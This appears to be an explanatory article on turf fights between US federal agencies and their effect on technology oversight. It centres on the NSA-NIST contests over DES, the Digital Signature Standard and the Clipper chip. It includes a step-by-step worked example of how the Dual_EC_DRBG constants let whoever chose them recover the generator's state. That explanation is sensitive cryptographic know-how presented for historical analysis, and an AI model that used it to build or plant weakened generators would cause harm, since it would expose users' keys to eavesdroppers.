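# Turf fights between US agencies and the government's capacity to oversee technology

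## Agencies, jurisdiction and what oversight capacity consists of

A turf fight is a contest between public bodies over who holds authority, money or information on a subject. US federal agencies have fought over technology since the 1970s, beginning with encryption. Later contests concerned the defense of government computer networks, drones, autonomous vehicles and, since 2026, the testing of the most capable AI models. An agency's jurisdiction is the set of subjects and actions over which law or presidential order gives it authority. Disputed or badly drawn jurisdiction can leave a government unable to find out what a technology does, or unable to act on what it learns. Low pay, a small budget or a weak law can cause the same problems, and much of the difficulty in judging these contests is telling the causes apart.

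### Where authority comes from

Congress creates most agencies by statute, and the statute sets out what the agency may do and for what purpose. These limits can be narrow. The Reclamation Act of 1902, for example, empowered a new Reclamation Service to develop water for irrigation but gave it no authority over flood control (Ellison, 1995, *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*). A dam can serve both purposes, and the Army Corps of Engineers later won a project on the Kings River in California, originally meant to serve farmers, by demonstrating its flood control benefits.

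Congress often sets a goal in statute, such as safe vehicles, and delegates the details to an agency, which writes the binding rules. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, 2019) reviews research arguing that politicians delegate more when they are less sure which policy will work. If that is right, agencies should have unusually wide discretion over new technology, where legislators are least sure.

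The president can rearrange some of this by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. An order can name a lead agency or require one department to consult another, and it needs no vote in Congress. It cannot override a statute or appropriate money, and the next president can cancel it.

In practice, an agency's authority depends on its funding as well as its legal powers, because it can keep those powers and lose the money it needs to use them. *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* (Zywicki, 2025) describes how Congress nearly halved the budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, in July 2025 without changing the bureau's powers or responsibilities.

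Two agencies usually come to share responsibility for a subject gradually. Caughey and colleagues point out that setting up a new agency is difficult and uncertain, so legislation often gives a new task to an existing agency, which can influence the terms. Over decades, the division of responsibilities becomes incoherent. Food is the standard example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes in *Food Safety* (2017) that one agency regulates frozen cheese pizza and another regulates frozen pizza with meat. Foods regulated by either agency can carry the same hazards. GAO reports that in 2024 one *Salmonella* outbreak came from cucumbers, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and another came from charcuterie, which the Agriculture Department's inspectors regulate. Together they caused 650 confirmed illnesses.

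### The bodies that recur

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department laboratory that writes technical standards and regulates nobody; the National Bureau of Standards until 1988 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department agency that gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Homeland Security agency that helps civilian departments and private infrastructure defend their networks |
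| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and rules |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Justice Department bureau that investigates federal crimes, including computer intrusions |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Makes public companies disclose what investors need to know |
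| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Regulates the safety of civil aircraft and manages the airspace |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigates crashes and issues recommendations, which bind nobody |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Regulates the radio spectrum outside the federal government's own use |
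| CAISI, later CAISSI | Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time); founded as the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI from 2025 and CAISSI from autumn 2026 |

President Truman set up the NSA by secret order in 1952, and its two missions conflict. Its intelligence mission is to intercept and read foreign communications, which means breaking codes. Its protective mission is to secure the systems that carry American military and classified information, which means making codes that nobody else can break. Keeping both missions in one agency makes sense because people who spend their careers breaking codes know best how codes fail.

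The NSA faces a conflict when foreigners and Americans rely on the same code. If its mathematicians find a flaw, reporting it closes off a source of intelligence, but keeping quiet leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds it. Outsiders can seldom check which choice the agency made, since most of the work is secret. When the NSA gives an opinion on a civilian product, it has more expertise than almost anyone else, but it also has an interest in the answer.

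### Budgets or autonomy

One explanation for why agencies fight over subjects is that officials want bigger budgets, as the economist William Niskanen argued in 1971. Friedman describes Niskanen's model, and rejects it, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. In the model, the legislature knows how much it values an agency's output, but only the agency knows what the output costs, which Miller and Moe call an effective monopoly over information about true costs. The agency therefore finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

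As a hypothetical example, suppose a legislature values *Q* inspections at 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars, and each inspection costs $60,000. The best number is 20, where the value of one more inspection equals its cost. The legislature then pays $1.2 million for inspections it values at $1.6 million. A budget-maximizing agency expands to 40 inspections, where cost and value are both $2.4 million, so the budget doubles and the net benefit falls from $400,000 to zero. If officials behave this way, we would expect every agency with a plausible claim to a new subject to seek control of it whenever it brings money.

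The political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had advised an FBI director in the 1970s, argued in his book about the bureau, *The Investigators* (1978), that the dominant motive of public executives is a desire for autonomy "and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional employees", as quoted in the New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*. In Wilson's *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), autonomy largely means undisputed jurisdiction. An autonomous agency has "few or no bureaucratic rivals", in a phrase Ellison quotes from the book, and few political constraints from above. Wilson also stressed that public agencies are not allowed to keep their earnings, so growth benefits their executives less than it would in a company.

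Wilson's best evidence is agencies that turned work down. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because, Ellison reports, he feared that undercover agents would be corrupted and spoil the bureau's image. davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed *Bureaucracy*, draws a different reason from the same book, which is that nobody can "solve" drug trafficking the way one solves a kidnapping. The Social Security Administration was proud of getting pension checks out on time, but when Congress made it judge who was truly disabled, it missed deadlines and morale collapsed. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two thirds of its budget.

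That last example is less damaging to Niskanen's model than it seems. According to the student notes archived as Wikisum's *Niskanen*, he amended the model in 1975 so that officials maximize the discretionary budget, the gap between what Congress provides and what the work costs. Food stamp money passes through to households, so an official who gives it up may lose little that was discretionary. The amended model could also fit another of Wilson's cases, in which military services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less Pentagon supervision. This brings the two accounts closer together, but Wilson's is more useful for technology because it explains why agencies refuse new work as well as why they seek it. If Wilson is right, an agency will fight hard for a new subject close to its core task and try to avoid one unlike anything its staff already do, even if it comes with funding. Wilson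 chose the cases and doubted that a general theory of organizations was possible, so this is a pattern to look for rather than a law.

Agencies can also protect their turf by avoiding conflict with each other. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, successor to the Reclamation Service, negotiated agreements that divided the Missouri Valley's water projects between them. Ellison notes that the agreements settled their jurisdictions and also hindered the formation of any other water agency.

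### Five parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to find out what a technology does and to act on what it finds. It has five parts, and an agency that is strong in four of them can still be ineffective if it is weak in the fifth.

*Expertise* means having people who understand the technology well enough to contradict its makers. It comes from specializing in one subject for a long time. It can also shield an agency from scrutiny when no other body has it. Ellison writes that few city council members or rival water agencies in Los Angeles could interpret and check the water department's proposals.

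*Access* means being able to directly examine material such as source code, crash data or an unreleased AI model. Without it, experts depend on what the maker chooses to hand over. The federal Grazing Service failed to regulate livestock on public land partly because it relied on ranchers for its information.

*Authority* is the legal power to act on a finding, for example by demanding records or ordering a recall. Even if the NTSB has excellent investigators and full access to a wreck, a manufacturer may ignore its recommendations. Agencies also leave some of their authority unused. davekasten repeats Wilson's example of workplace safety inspectors who wrote up clear but minor safety violations and neglected health hazards that mattered more but were harder to measure.

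*Independence* is freedom from parties with a stake in the answer. Regulated companies have such a stake, and parts of government can too. The NSA has one because of its intelligence mission, and a department can have one if its job is to promote the industry it examines.

*Publication* means releasing findings in a form that outsiders can check. Agencies, according to Ellison, tend to release information in ways that support their own preferences, so an unpublished finding deserves some suspicion. But secrecy is sometimes right, because details of a security flaw help attackers until somebody fixes it. When findings are kept secret, though, outsiders cannot tell a careful test from a careless one.

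### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines three terms for divided jurisdiction. Fragmentation occurs when more than one federal agency is "involved in the same broad area of national need" and there are opportunities to improve service. Overlap occurs when agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication is narrower and occurs when two or more agencies or programs carry out identical activities or provide "the same services" to the same people. GAO treats the three as points on a continuum. It has no matching term for a gap, a risk that no agency has both the authority and the means to examine.

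The safety of household products shows how these differ. Eight agencies oversaw it in 2014, which is fragmentation. Hand-held infant carriers are an example of overlap, because they fall under NHTSA when parents use them as car seats and under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when parents use them elsewhere. It would be duplication if both agencies ran the same test on the same carriers for the same purpose. Some recreational boating equipment may fall into a gap, because GAO found it unclear whether the Coast Guard or the CPSC was responsible for it. Coast Guard officials said they worked with the commission informally and infrequently, and GAO warned that some hazards might go unregulated.

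GAO cautions that its definitions indicate neither the root cause of an arrangement nor whether its results are good or bad. In the case of the infant carriers, agencies reported that their different kinds of expertise made oversight more comprehensive. But gaps can remain even when many agencies work on the same problem. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts 13 agencies that have overlapping efforts against consumer scams but do not work together on data about how common scams are.

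Changing agencies' jurisdictions takes a long time. By January 2025, the White House had still not acted on the food safety strategy that GAO recommended in 2017, and the Agriculture Department had disputed the need for one. Where a statute sets the jurisdiction, only Congress can change it. GAO finds that Congress has implemented 43 percent of the proposals addressed to it in GAO's annual reports on duplication and savings since 2011, while agencies have implemented 74 percent of theirs. The comparison is rough because many of the proposals concern costs, not jurisdiction.

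### Rival explanations for a weak agency

When an agency fails to examine a dangerous technology after years of fighting a rival for control of it, the fight may have had little to do with the failure, even though it is the more vivid part of the story.

Federal pay for security and AI specialists is well below what technology companies offer, whether or not an agency has a rival. Budgets and staffing also fall for political reasons. The administration that took office in 2025 moved to lay off as much as 90 percent of the consumer finance bureau's staff, according to Zywicki, and no competing regulator was behind it. An agency's founding law can also limit what it does. The CPSC cannot make information-sharing agreements with foreign regulators, according to GAO, because it cannot let them disclose the confidential business information it would send. Agencies may also have too much work.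 When GAO asked why the FDA had not completed several food safety duties, officials cited competing priorities and a reorganization in October 2024. Officials have reason to prefer such explanations to admitting failure, but the explanations could still be true.

Research on bureaucracy offers only limited help here. Caughey and colleagues note that formal models of agencies rarely include a shortage of money or qualified staff. They also describe a problem of observational equivalence: an agency that obeys Congress perfectly and one that Congress cannot control may look identical from outside, because Congress steps in in neither case. Turf fights raise a similar problem, since an agency that has lost a fight and one that never wanted the task both end up doing nothing. An agency's weakness can also be a cause of turf fights rather than a result, because it encourages rivals to take over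 the agency's work.

Some evidence can help show whether a turf fight weakened an agency's capacity. If expertise left before the fight began, the fight did not cause that loss. Comparing the agency with one that had the same pay scale and a similar budget but no rival also helps. The most direct evidence is a record of one body blocking another, such as by refusing to share data or vetoing a standard. Such records survive mainly from open fights. An agency that quietly declines a task leaves much less paper, so the documented cases probably overstate the harm from agencies grabbing jurisdiction and understate the harm from agencies refusing it.

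## Civilian encryption standards: the standards bureau and the NSA, 1972 to 1994

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, later NIST, began a program to protect the data on federal computers. The Brooks Act of 1965 had made the Bureau responsible for federal computer standards, and it wanted a single public cipher that any agency or company could use. Few of its staff could evaluate a cipher. Smid and Branstad (1988), both Bureau employees, recall in *The Data Encryption Standard* that the market for cryptographers outside military and intelligence circles was small.

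The Bureau asked the public for designs in May 1973. It also asked the NSA to evaluate any submissions, or to supply a cipher if there were none. The Bureau received few designs, and the NSA thought none suitable. A second call in August 1974 brought in a cipher from IBM, which had been working on encryption since the late 1960s. According to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), IBM submitted it at the NSA's suggestion, shortened its key on the NSA's advice, and kept some of the design criteria secret at the NSA's request. The Bureau published the design in March 1975 and adopted it in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

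DES scrambles text in 16 rounds using a secret key of 56 bits (ones and zeros). The receiver uses the same key to reverse the process. Each round uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, to replace groups of bits with other groups. Critics were suspicious of the tables because nobody outside IBM and the NSA knew how the designers had chosen them. If someone had hidden a "trap door" in the tables, that person could read messages that were safe from everyone else.

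Critics also suspected that the key was too short. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls that before he saw the design, while he was at Stanford, he reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard so strong that it could not read the messages, but would get "a terrible black eye" if it endorsed a weak one and somebody found out. When the Bureau published the proposal, he thought the NSA's solution was a basic system that might be sound but had slightly too few keys.

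### The arithmetic of a 56-bit key

A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker with a sample of scrambled text and its original can try one key after another until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Diffie and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman described a machine for this, first in a letter to the Bureau in 1975 and then in a 1977 paper. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second:

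7.2 × 10^16 keys ÷ 10^12 keys per second = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

Hellman and Diffie put the cost of the machine at $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford but most criminals could not. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so eight more bits would have multiplied the price of an equally fast attack by 256, to about $5 billion, and eight fewer would have cut it to about $80,000. They argued that the longer key would probably defeat even intelligence agencies, while the shorter one could be broken by almost any reasonably sized organization.

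Other specialists thought the machine would be much harder to build. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), most participants at a Bureau workshop in August 1976 expected construction to take two to ten years and a full search between six months and ten years more, at a cost of $10 million to $12 million. The report of a second workshop, NBS (1977), records estimates of $72 million and $200 million for a faster machine, and a claim that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. Smid and Branstad write that users and vendors agreed the key could have been longer at little extra cost. But they judged 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years, and there was concern that a longer key would make products impossible to export.

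In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. It was about eleven times slower than the machine Diffie and Hellman had described and cost an eightieth as much, so the price of testing a key had fallen only about sevenfold in 21 years. Chip prices had fallen much further, so Diffie and Hellman's $20 million estimate was probably too low for 1977, though a nonprofit's first machine is a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could have built.

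The critics were right that the key would become too short. Nobody had planned for lengthening it, and the government was slow to replace it. Richard George, who served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the evaluators had wanted DES to be as strong as possible but never expected it to last so long.

### The Senate's investigation

The Senate committee investigated the NSA's role in late 1977 and published its conclusions in April 1978. It found that NSA officials had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, and had certified that, to their knowledge, the finished cipher had no mathematical weakness. It also concluded that they "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. The committee declined to settle the dispute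 over search times, but reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

The full study stayed classified, so outsiders had to take these conclusions largely on trust. Later research supports the conclusion about the tables. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method of attacking such ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the method in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request, so the secrecy had concealed a strength of the cipher. Very good tables and a short key left brute force as the best attack, which only a rich organization could then afford. That fits Diffie's guess about what the NSA wanted but does not prove it.

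DES was still a commercial success. By 1988 the system large banks use to settle payments used it to protect 560,000 messages a week, worth $1.5 trillion. Smid and Branstad attribute its success partly to the federal endorsement, which companies took as a sign of approved security.

### Directive 145 and the Computer Security Act

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which authorized the director of the NSA to review and approve all security standards for federal information systems, including the Bureau's. A new committee under an assistant secretary of defense would issue operating policies. Defense and intelligence agencies had 12 votes on the committee, and civilian agencies had 10. The directive covered classified information and a new category of sensitive but unclassified information, which it did not clearly define. *Computer Security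 Act of 1987*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, quotes an internal memorandum in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

The NSA was also trying to retire DES. In 1985 it announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products after 1987, although nobody had publicly reported a security problem. It planned to replace DES with a classified cipher under its control. A representative of the American Bankers Association objected that banks would have to pay for the switch, that the NSA might control the keys, and that nobody could use a classified cipher internationally. The NSA then advised limiting DES to financial transactions. The Bureau reaffirmed the standard in 1988 without that limit.

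Opposition to the directive grew in October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy defining "sensitive" information. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered all data that anyone would spend money on. Database companies feared that the NSA would restrict what they could sell. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987, after negotiations with the committees considering a bill to put a civilian agency in charge.

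*Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, sets out the two agencies' positions. General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the bill would give the Bureau work his staff were already doing, creating a second program for civilian computers alongside the one for defense. Kammer answered that the two agencies complemented each other and had worked well together, but he conceded that the NSA had technical skills that the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. Dan Glickman, the bill's sponsor, said that "civilian preeminence" in setting the standards was central to the bill.

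The bill became law in January 1988. The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the Bureau responsible for standards protecting sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers, and directed it to draw on the NSA's advice "where appropriate". The Bureau had no authority over national security systems. An advisory board, with members from industry and at least one from the NSA, would report problems to the Commerce Department, the NSA and Congress.

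### The 1989 memorandum

On March 23 and 24, 1989, the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on how to carry out the Act. Kammer, by then acting director, signed for the standards bureau, which had been renamed NIST. *Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the memorandum, which differs from the Act on several points.

| Subject | The Act | The memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the NSA | NIST draws on it "where appropriate" | NIST will request it "on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques" |
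| NSA guidelines and ratings | NIST uses NSA guidelines to the extent that it finds them suitable | NIST keeps that discretion, but accepts NSA ratings of secure computers "without requiring additional evaluation" |
| Issuing a standard | The Secretary of Commerce issues it | A working group of three NIST and three NSA employees first reviews security techniques, before any public disclosure |
| Disagreement | Only the president may overrule the Secretary, with prompt notice to Congress | After 60 days either agency may go to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the issue may go on to the president; "no action shall be taken" until then |
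| Research | NIST may study vulnerabilities and devise protections | Lists research programs for the NSA and none for NIST |

In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) testified to the House for GAO on May 4, 1989, that NIST appeared to have granted the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. He was most worried that the appeal procedure allowed the president to stop a standard before the Secretary of Commerce had issued it, in which case Congress might never find out. NIST officials maintained that the review covered only proposed research projects, but Socolar replied that the NSA could still significantly delay work that NIST thought warranted. He acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary, who might still exercise strong control.

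The NSA denied having any veto. In written answers published by a Houston Chronicle reporter in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency pointed out that unresolved issues could go to the president and that NIST's director had not referred any since taking office in 1990. The absence of appeals is weak evidence of agreement, however. GAO found in 1993 that the working group's members had disagreed at several meetings over a standard for exchanging keys, and that neither agency had taken any dispute to its Secretary. Because the group was evenly split and no action was allowed while a dispute was unresolved, the side that wanted no standard got its way by waiting. NIST could have ended the memorandum on six months' notice, but it was still in force in November 1993.

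### The Digital Signature Standard

The standard for exchanging keys mattered because DES requires sender and receiver to share a secret key before they can communicate, and somebody has to deliver it. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key in advance. Each user publishes one of two matched keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, or a DES key, that only the holder of the private key can read. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, was the most widely accepted method and could be used for both encryption and signatures.

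The Bureau had asked for public-key designs in 1982, and the company that owned RSA was willing to negotiate the rights. GAO cites a 1987 internal memorandum recording that the Bureau ended the project at the NSA's request. NIST tried again in 1989 through the working group, where NIST's members preferred RSA. The NSA briefed them on its work seven months after the first request. It had excluded RSA, and it developed an algorithm that could be used to sign messages but not to exchange keys. NIST announced the algorithm in August 1991 as the proposed Digital Signature Standard.

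Most private comments on the proposed signature standard were negative. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, and companies expected that they would have to support one signature system for the government and another for everyone else. RSA also checked signatures faster, which matters because a bank signs an electronic check once but may verify it many times. NIST met one objection by allowing longer keys. Its own advisory board voted in December 1991 to tell the director that the standard had grave problems.

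The NSA defended the choice in its answers to Abernathy, saying that users would not have to pay royalties, that the method suited federal systems with very large numbers of users, and that the agency had approved it for signing even classified data in selected systems. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a different signature method, but they do not explain why the government offered no companion standard for exchanging keys. GAO attributes that omission to the concerns of the NSA and the FBI.

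The record is clearer for a much smaller standard, a method of generating DES keys that an attacker could not predict. NIST asked for help with it in 1989, but the NSA disapproved and gave none, and NIST dropped the project. According to a NIST memorandum, the NSA did not think NIST had the responsibility to publish such a standard, and its chief concern was that the private sector would develop stronger key management and so have better security. Three years later the NSA assured Abernathy that it had "no role in limiting the power of cryptographic schemes" that the American public used. The memorandum is only NIST's account of the conversation, but it is hard to reconcile with that assurance.

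### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a program intended to give the public strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. The NSA designed the system, including its classified cipher, Skipjack (ACM 1994). Skipjack used 80-bit keys, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. The first product was Clipper, a chip for telephones.

The program relied on key escrow, in which third parties hold the means of decoding a message until someone with legal authority asks for it. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies each kept one part of it. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key for it. The chip then sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the conversation key. Police with authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both parts of the chip's permanent key, and use them to recover the conversation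 key.

The NSA had begun work on the system more than three years before the government asked for public comment in June 1993. By then the main choices were fixed, and several of them discouraged buyers. The cipher was classified, so independent cryptographers could not examine it openly. A summary on the book site Skoob of Diffie and Susan Landau's history mentions protests about civil liberties and the need for special hardware. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The administration chose two agencies to hold the keys, NIST and a branch of the Treasury, and both answered to the president.

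The program was also voluntary, and NIST defended it on that basis before the Senate. *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* (Kammer, 1994) described "voluntary key escrow encryption" and how it would protect privacy. But a criminal who feared wiretaps could use another product. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could also keep the Skipjack encryption and forge the part of the signal that the police needed. The Commerce Department had adopted the system as a federal standard that February, but few people bought the chips, and by 1996 Clipper was defunct.

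### Expertise, gaps and duplication

The NSA's budget and staff numbers were classified, so its resources cannot be fully compared with NIST's, which were small. A NIST representative told GAO in the early 1990s that the agency lacked the resources to develop and evaluate cryptographic algorithms without assistance. In 1999 its whole computer security division had about 50 employees, none of them senior officials, according to Government Executive's *NIST chided for computer security efforts* (1999). The division was asking for $1 million, though the chairman of its advisory board thought it should seek $10 million. Its acting chief, Miles Smid, who had also written about DES, said the staff was larger than it had been for some time, so it was presumably smaller during at least part of the contest with the NSA.

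These figures support the first part of the NSA's defence, that cryptographers were scarce and it employed most of them. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, told the Senate committee's investigators in the 1970s that the NSA had the only competent cryptographic expertise in government. A second group would have been expensive to build and might have been worse.

The other part of the defence is that other countries can use a good public cipher to protect their military and diplomatic messages, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Protecting Assets by Cryptography* said in 1981, and the United States then loses intelligence. That loss could be large, but GAO did not evaluate whether the national security and law enforcement concerns were valid, and few people outside the intelligence agencies had the information to do so.

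The Bureau already lacked cryptographers in 1973, so the contest with the NSA cannot have caused NIST's shortage. The memorandum probably prolonged the shortage, because an agency that must ask another for help on every cryptographic question has less reason to hire its own cryptographers. NIST still depended on the NSA's help when it later approved the NSA's flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG.

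The contest left the government without a public-key standard for exchanging keys from 1982 until at least the end of 1993, and industry representatives told GAO that the delay had hindered their products. Duplication fell mostly on companies, which faced the prospect of supporting both RSA and the federal signature method. Odom had predicted duplication inside the government, but NIST never had the staff to reproduce the NSA's work.

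Other weaknesses in federal computer security had little to do with who set the standards. When GAO surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies in 1985, it found all of them vulnerable, in some cases because nobody changed the passwords periodically. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) concluded that neither NIST nor the NSA was doing enough for computer security generally, and that each agency's main mission limited its involvement.

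Much of the apparent turf fight was also a disagreement about policy. A single agency with all the authority would still have had to choose between protecting American messages and reading foreign ones. The FBI wanted limits on encryption for its own reasons, and the White House sponsored Clipper. Export controls would have discouraged strong ciphers even if NIST had written every standard alone. The dropped key-generation project is the best evidence that jurisdiction mattered separately, because the NSA objected to NIST's authority to publish the standard as well as to the standard's effects.

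NIST's passivity is harder to explain by policy or money. The Commerce Department had opposed an earlier version of the Computer Security Act in 1985, arguing that existing law made it unnecessary. After Congress gave NIST the authority anyway, its acting director signed away much of that authority within 14 months, and NIST then went through years of disagreement without making an appeal. NIST was a small laboratory that depended on the NSA for help, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel. It may also have been reluctant to take on work far from its core task, as Wilson found some agencies to be.

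## A flawed random number generator and the open competitions

A strong cipher is no protection if an attacker can guess the key. Computers are bad at producing unguessable numbers because a program given the same input always gives the same results. Cryptographic software therefore gathers unpredictable data, such as electrical noise, and feeds it as a seed to a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG), which stretches it into a long stream of bits. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and updates it with each block of output. Until the generator receives fresh unpredictable data, anyone who learns the state can compute every later block and any key the software makes from those blocks.

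A flaw in a random number generator is hard to notice because the output still looks random. In 2006 a maintainer of the Debian operating system disabled the code that seeded one widely used generator. For almost two years, the affected machines could generate only about 32,768 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to list them all in advance.

In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, two of which the NSA had supplied. The design of one of those two, Dual_EC_DRBG, allowed whoever chose its constants to work out its internal state.

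### Two points on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, where all the arithmetic is on remainders after division by a prime number. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, and adding *n* copies of a point *Q* gives a point called *nQ*. Computing *nQ* from *n* and *Q* is quick, but recovering *n* from *Q* and *nQ* is thought to be far beyond any ordinary computer if the curve is large enough.

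Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*. On its smallest curve, if the current state is *s*, each step works like this:

1. The generator computes *sQ*, takes its 256-bit *x*-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It computes *sP*, and the *x*-coordinate of that point becomes the new state.

Since both points lie on the same curve, some number *d* satisfies *P* = *dQ*. Nobody can feasibly compute *d* from the points. But someone who picks *Q* and *d* first and then publishes *P* = *dQ* knows it from the start, and can use the fact that

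*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

So multiplying the output point by *d* gives the point whose *x*-coordinate is the next state. The attacker sees 240 bits of the output point's *x*-coordinate and has to guess the other 16, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 candidates. About half correspond to no point on the curve. Each of the rest gives a possible state, and the attacker finds the right one by using each to predict the next output and comparing the prediction with the actual output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

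A small example, in which no output bits are missing, shows how the trick works. The curve is *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 modulo 17, with *Q* = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, so *P* = *dQ* = (10, 6). A generator in state 2 outputs 6, because 2*Q* = (6, 3), and moves to state 16, because 2*P* = (16, 13). An observer who sees the 6 and knows *d* can triple the point (6, 3) to get (16, 13). This reveals that the new state is 16, so the observer can predict that the next output will be 10.

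An eavesdropper can often get the raw output this requires. Web connections, for example, begin with an unencrypted exchange of random numbers, and the software may then draw a secret key from the same generator.

The designers could have ruled all this out by deriving the points from a public seed so that nobody knew *d*. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, notes in the slides *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST's standards included a mechanism for this, but apparently nobody ever used it. Dropping more bits would also have helped, because with 128 bits missing, even someone who knew *d* would face 2^128 candidates. Dropping too few bits also gave the output a slight statistical bias, which alone violated NIST's requirements.

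### The warnings and the withdrawal

The drafters knew about the bias and the possible back door. Kelsey writes that people identified both while the standard was still in development, and that the changes made in response were inadequate. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack at a cryptography conference. In a test with points they had chosen themselves, they needed only 32 bytes of output to find the generator's internal state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had known of the problem.

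Kelsey gives several reasons why NIST left the generator in place for six more years. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and had relied on the NSA for it. The small committee editing the standard ignored or minimized outside criticism. The generator had an advocate on a parallel industry committee with the same authors, and keeping it would let existing products comply. Poor records made it hard to reconstruct who had decided what.

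NIST looks more like an agency that had stopped contesting the subject than one that had lost a turf fight. The law at the time, as NIST described it in 2014, made NIST responsible for civilian standards and required it to consult agencies such as the NSA, but did not oblige it to accept what they offered. The 1989 memorandum may have helped make deference a habit, but a committee can keep a bad design without any rivalry between agencies if it has one persuasive member and an existing product to protect.

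In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report on a program to influence commercial encryption standards. The New York Times linked the program to the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST told the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in 2015.

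### What is known about the NSA's intent

NIST confirms that the NSA supplied the generator, and it is mathematically certain that whoever chose the points could have kept *d*. That the NSA did keep it is an inference, and well-informed writers differ in how firmly they state it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted a back door, while Kelsey writes only that it "is alleged to have done this".

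The evidence for intent is circumstantial but strong. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a member of the drafting group told Kelsey that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key, that the NSA had rejected the idea of choosing it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, though it did not publish them. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the company RSA had made the generator the default in its security software under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied intending to weaken its products. Speed is an unlikely reason for promoting Dual_EC_DRBG, which Schneier pointed out in 2007 was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

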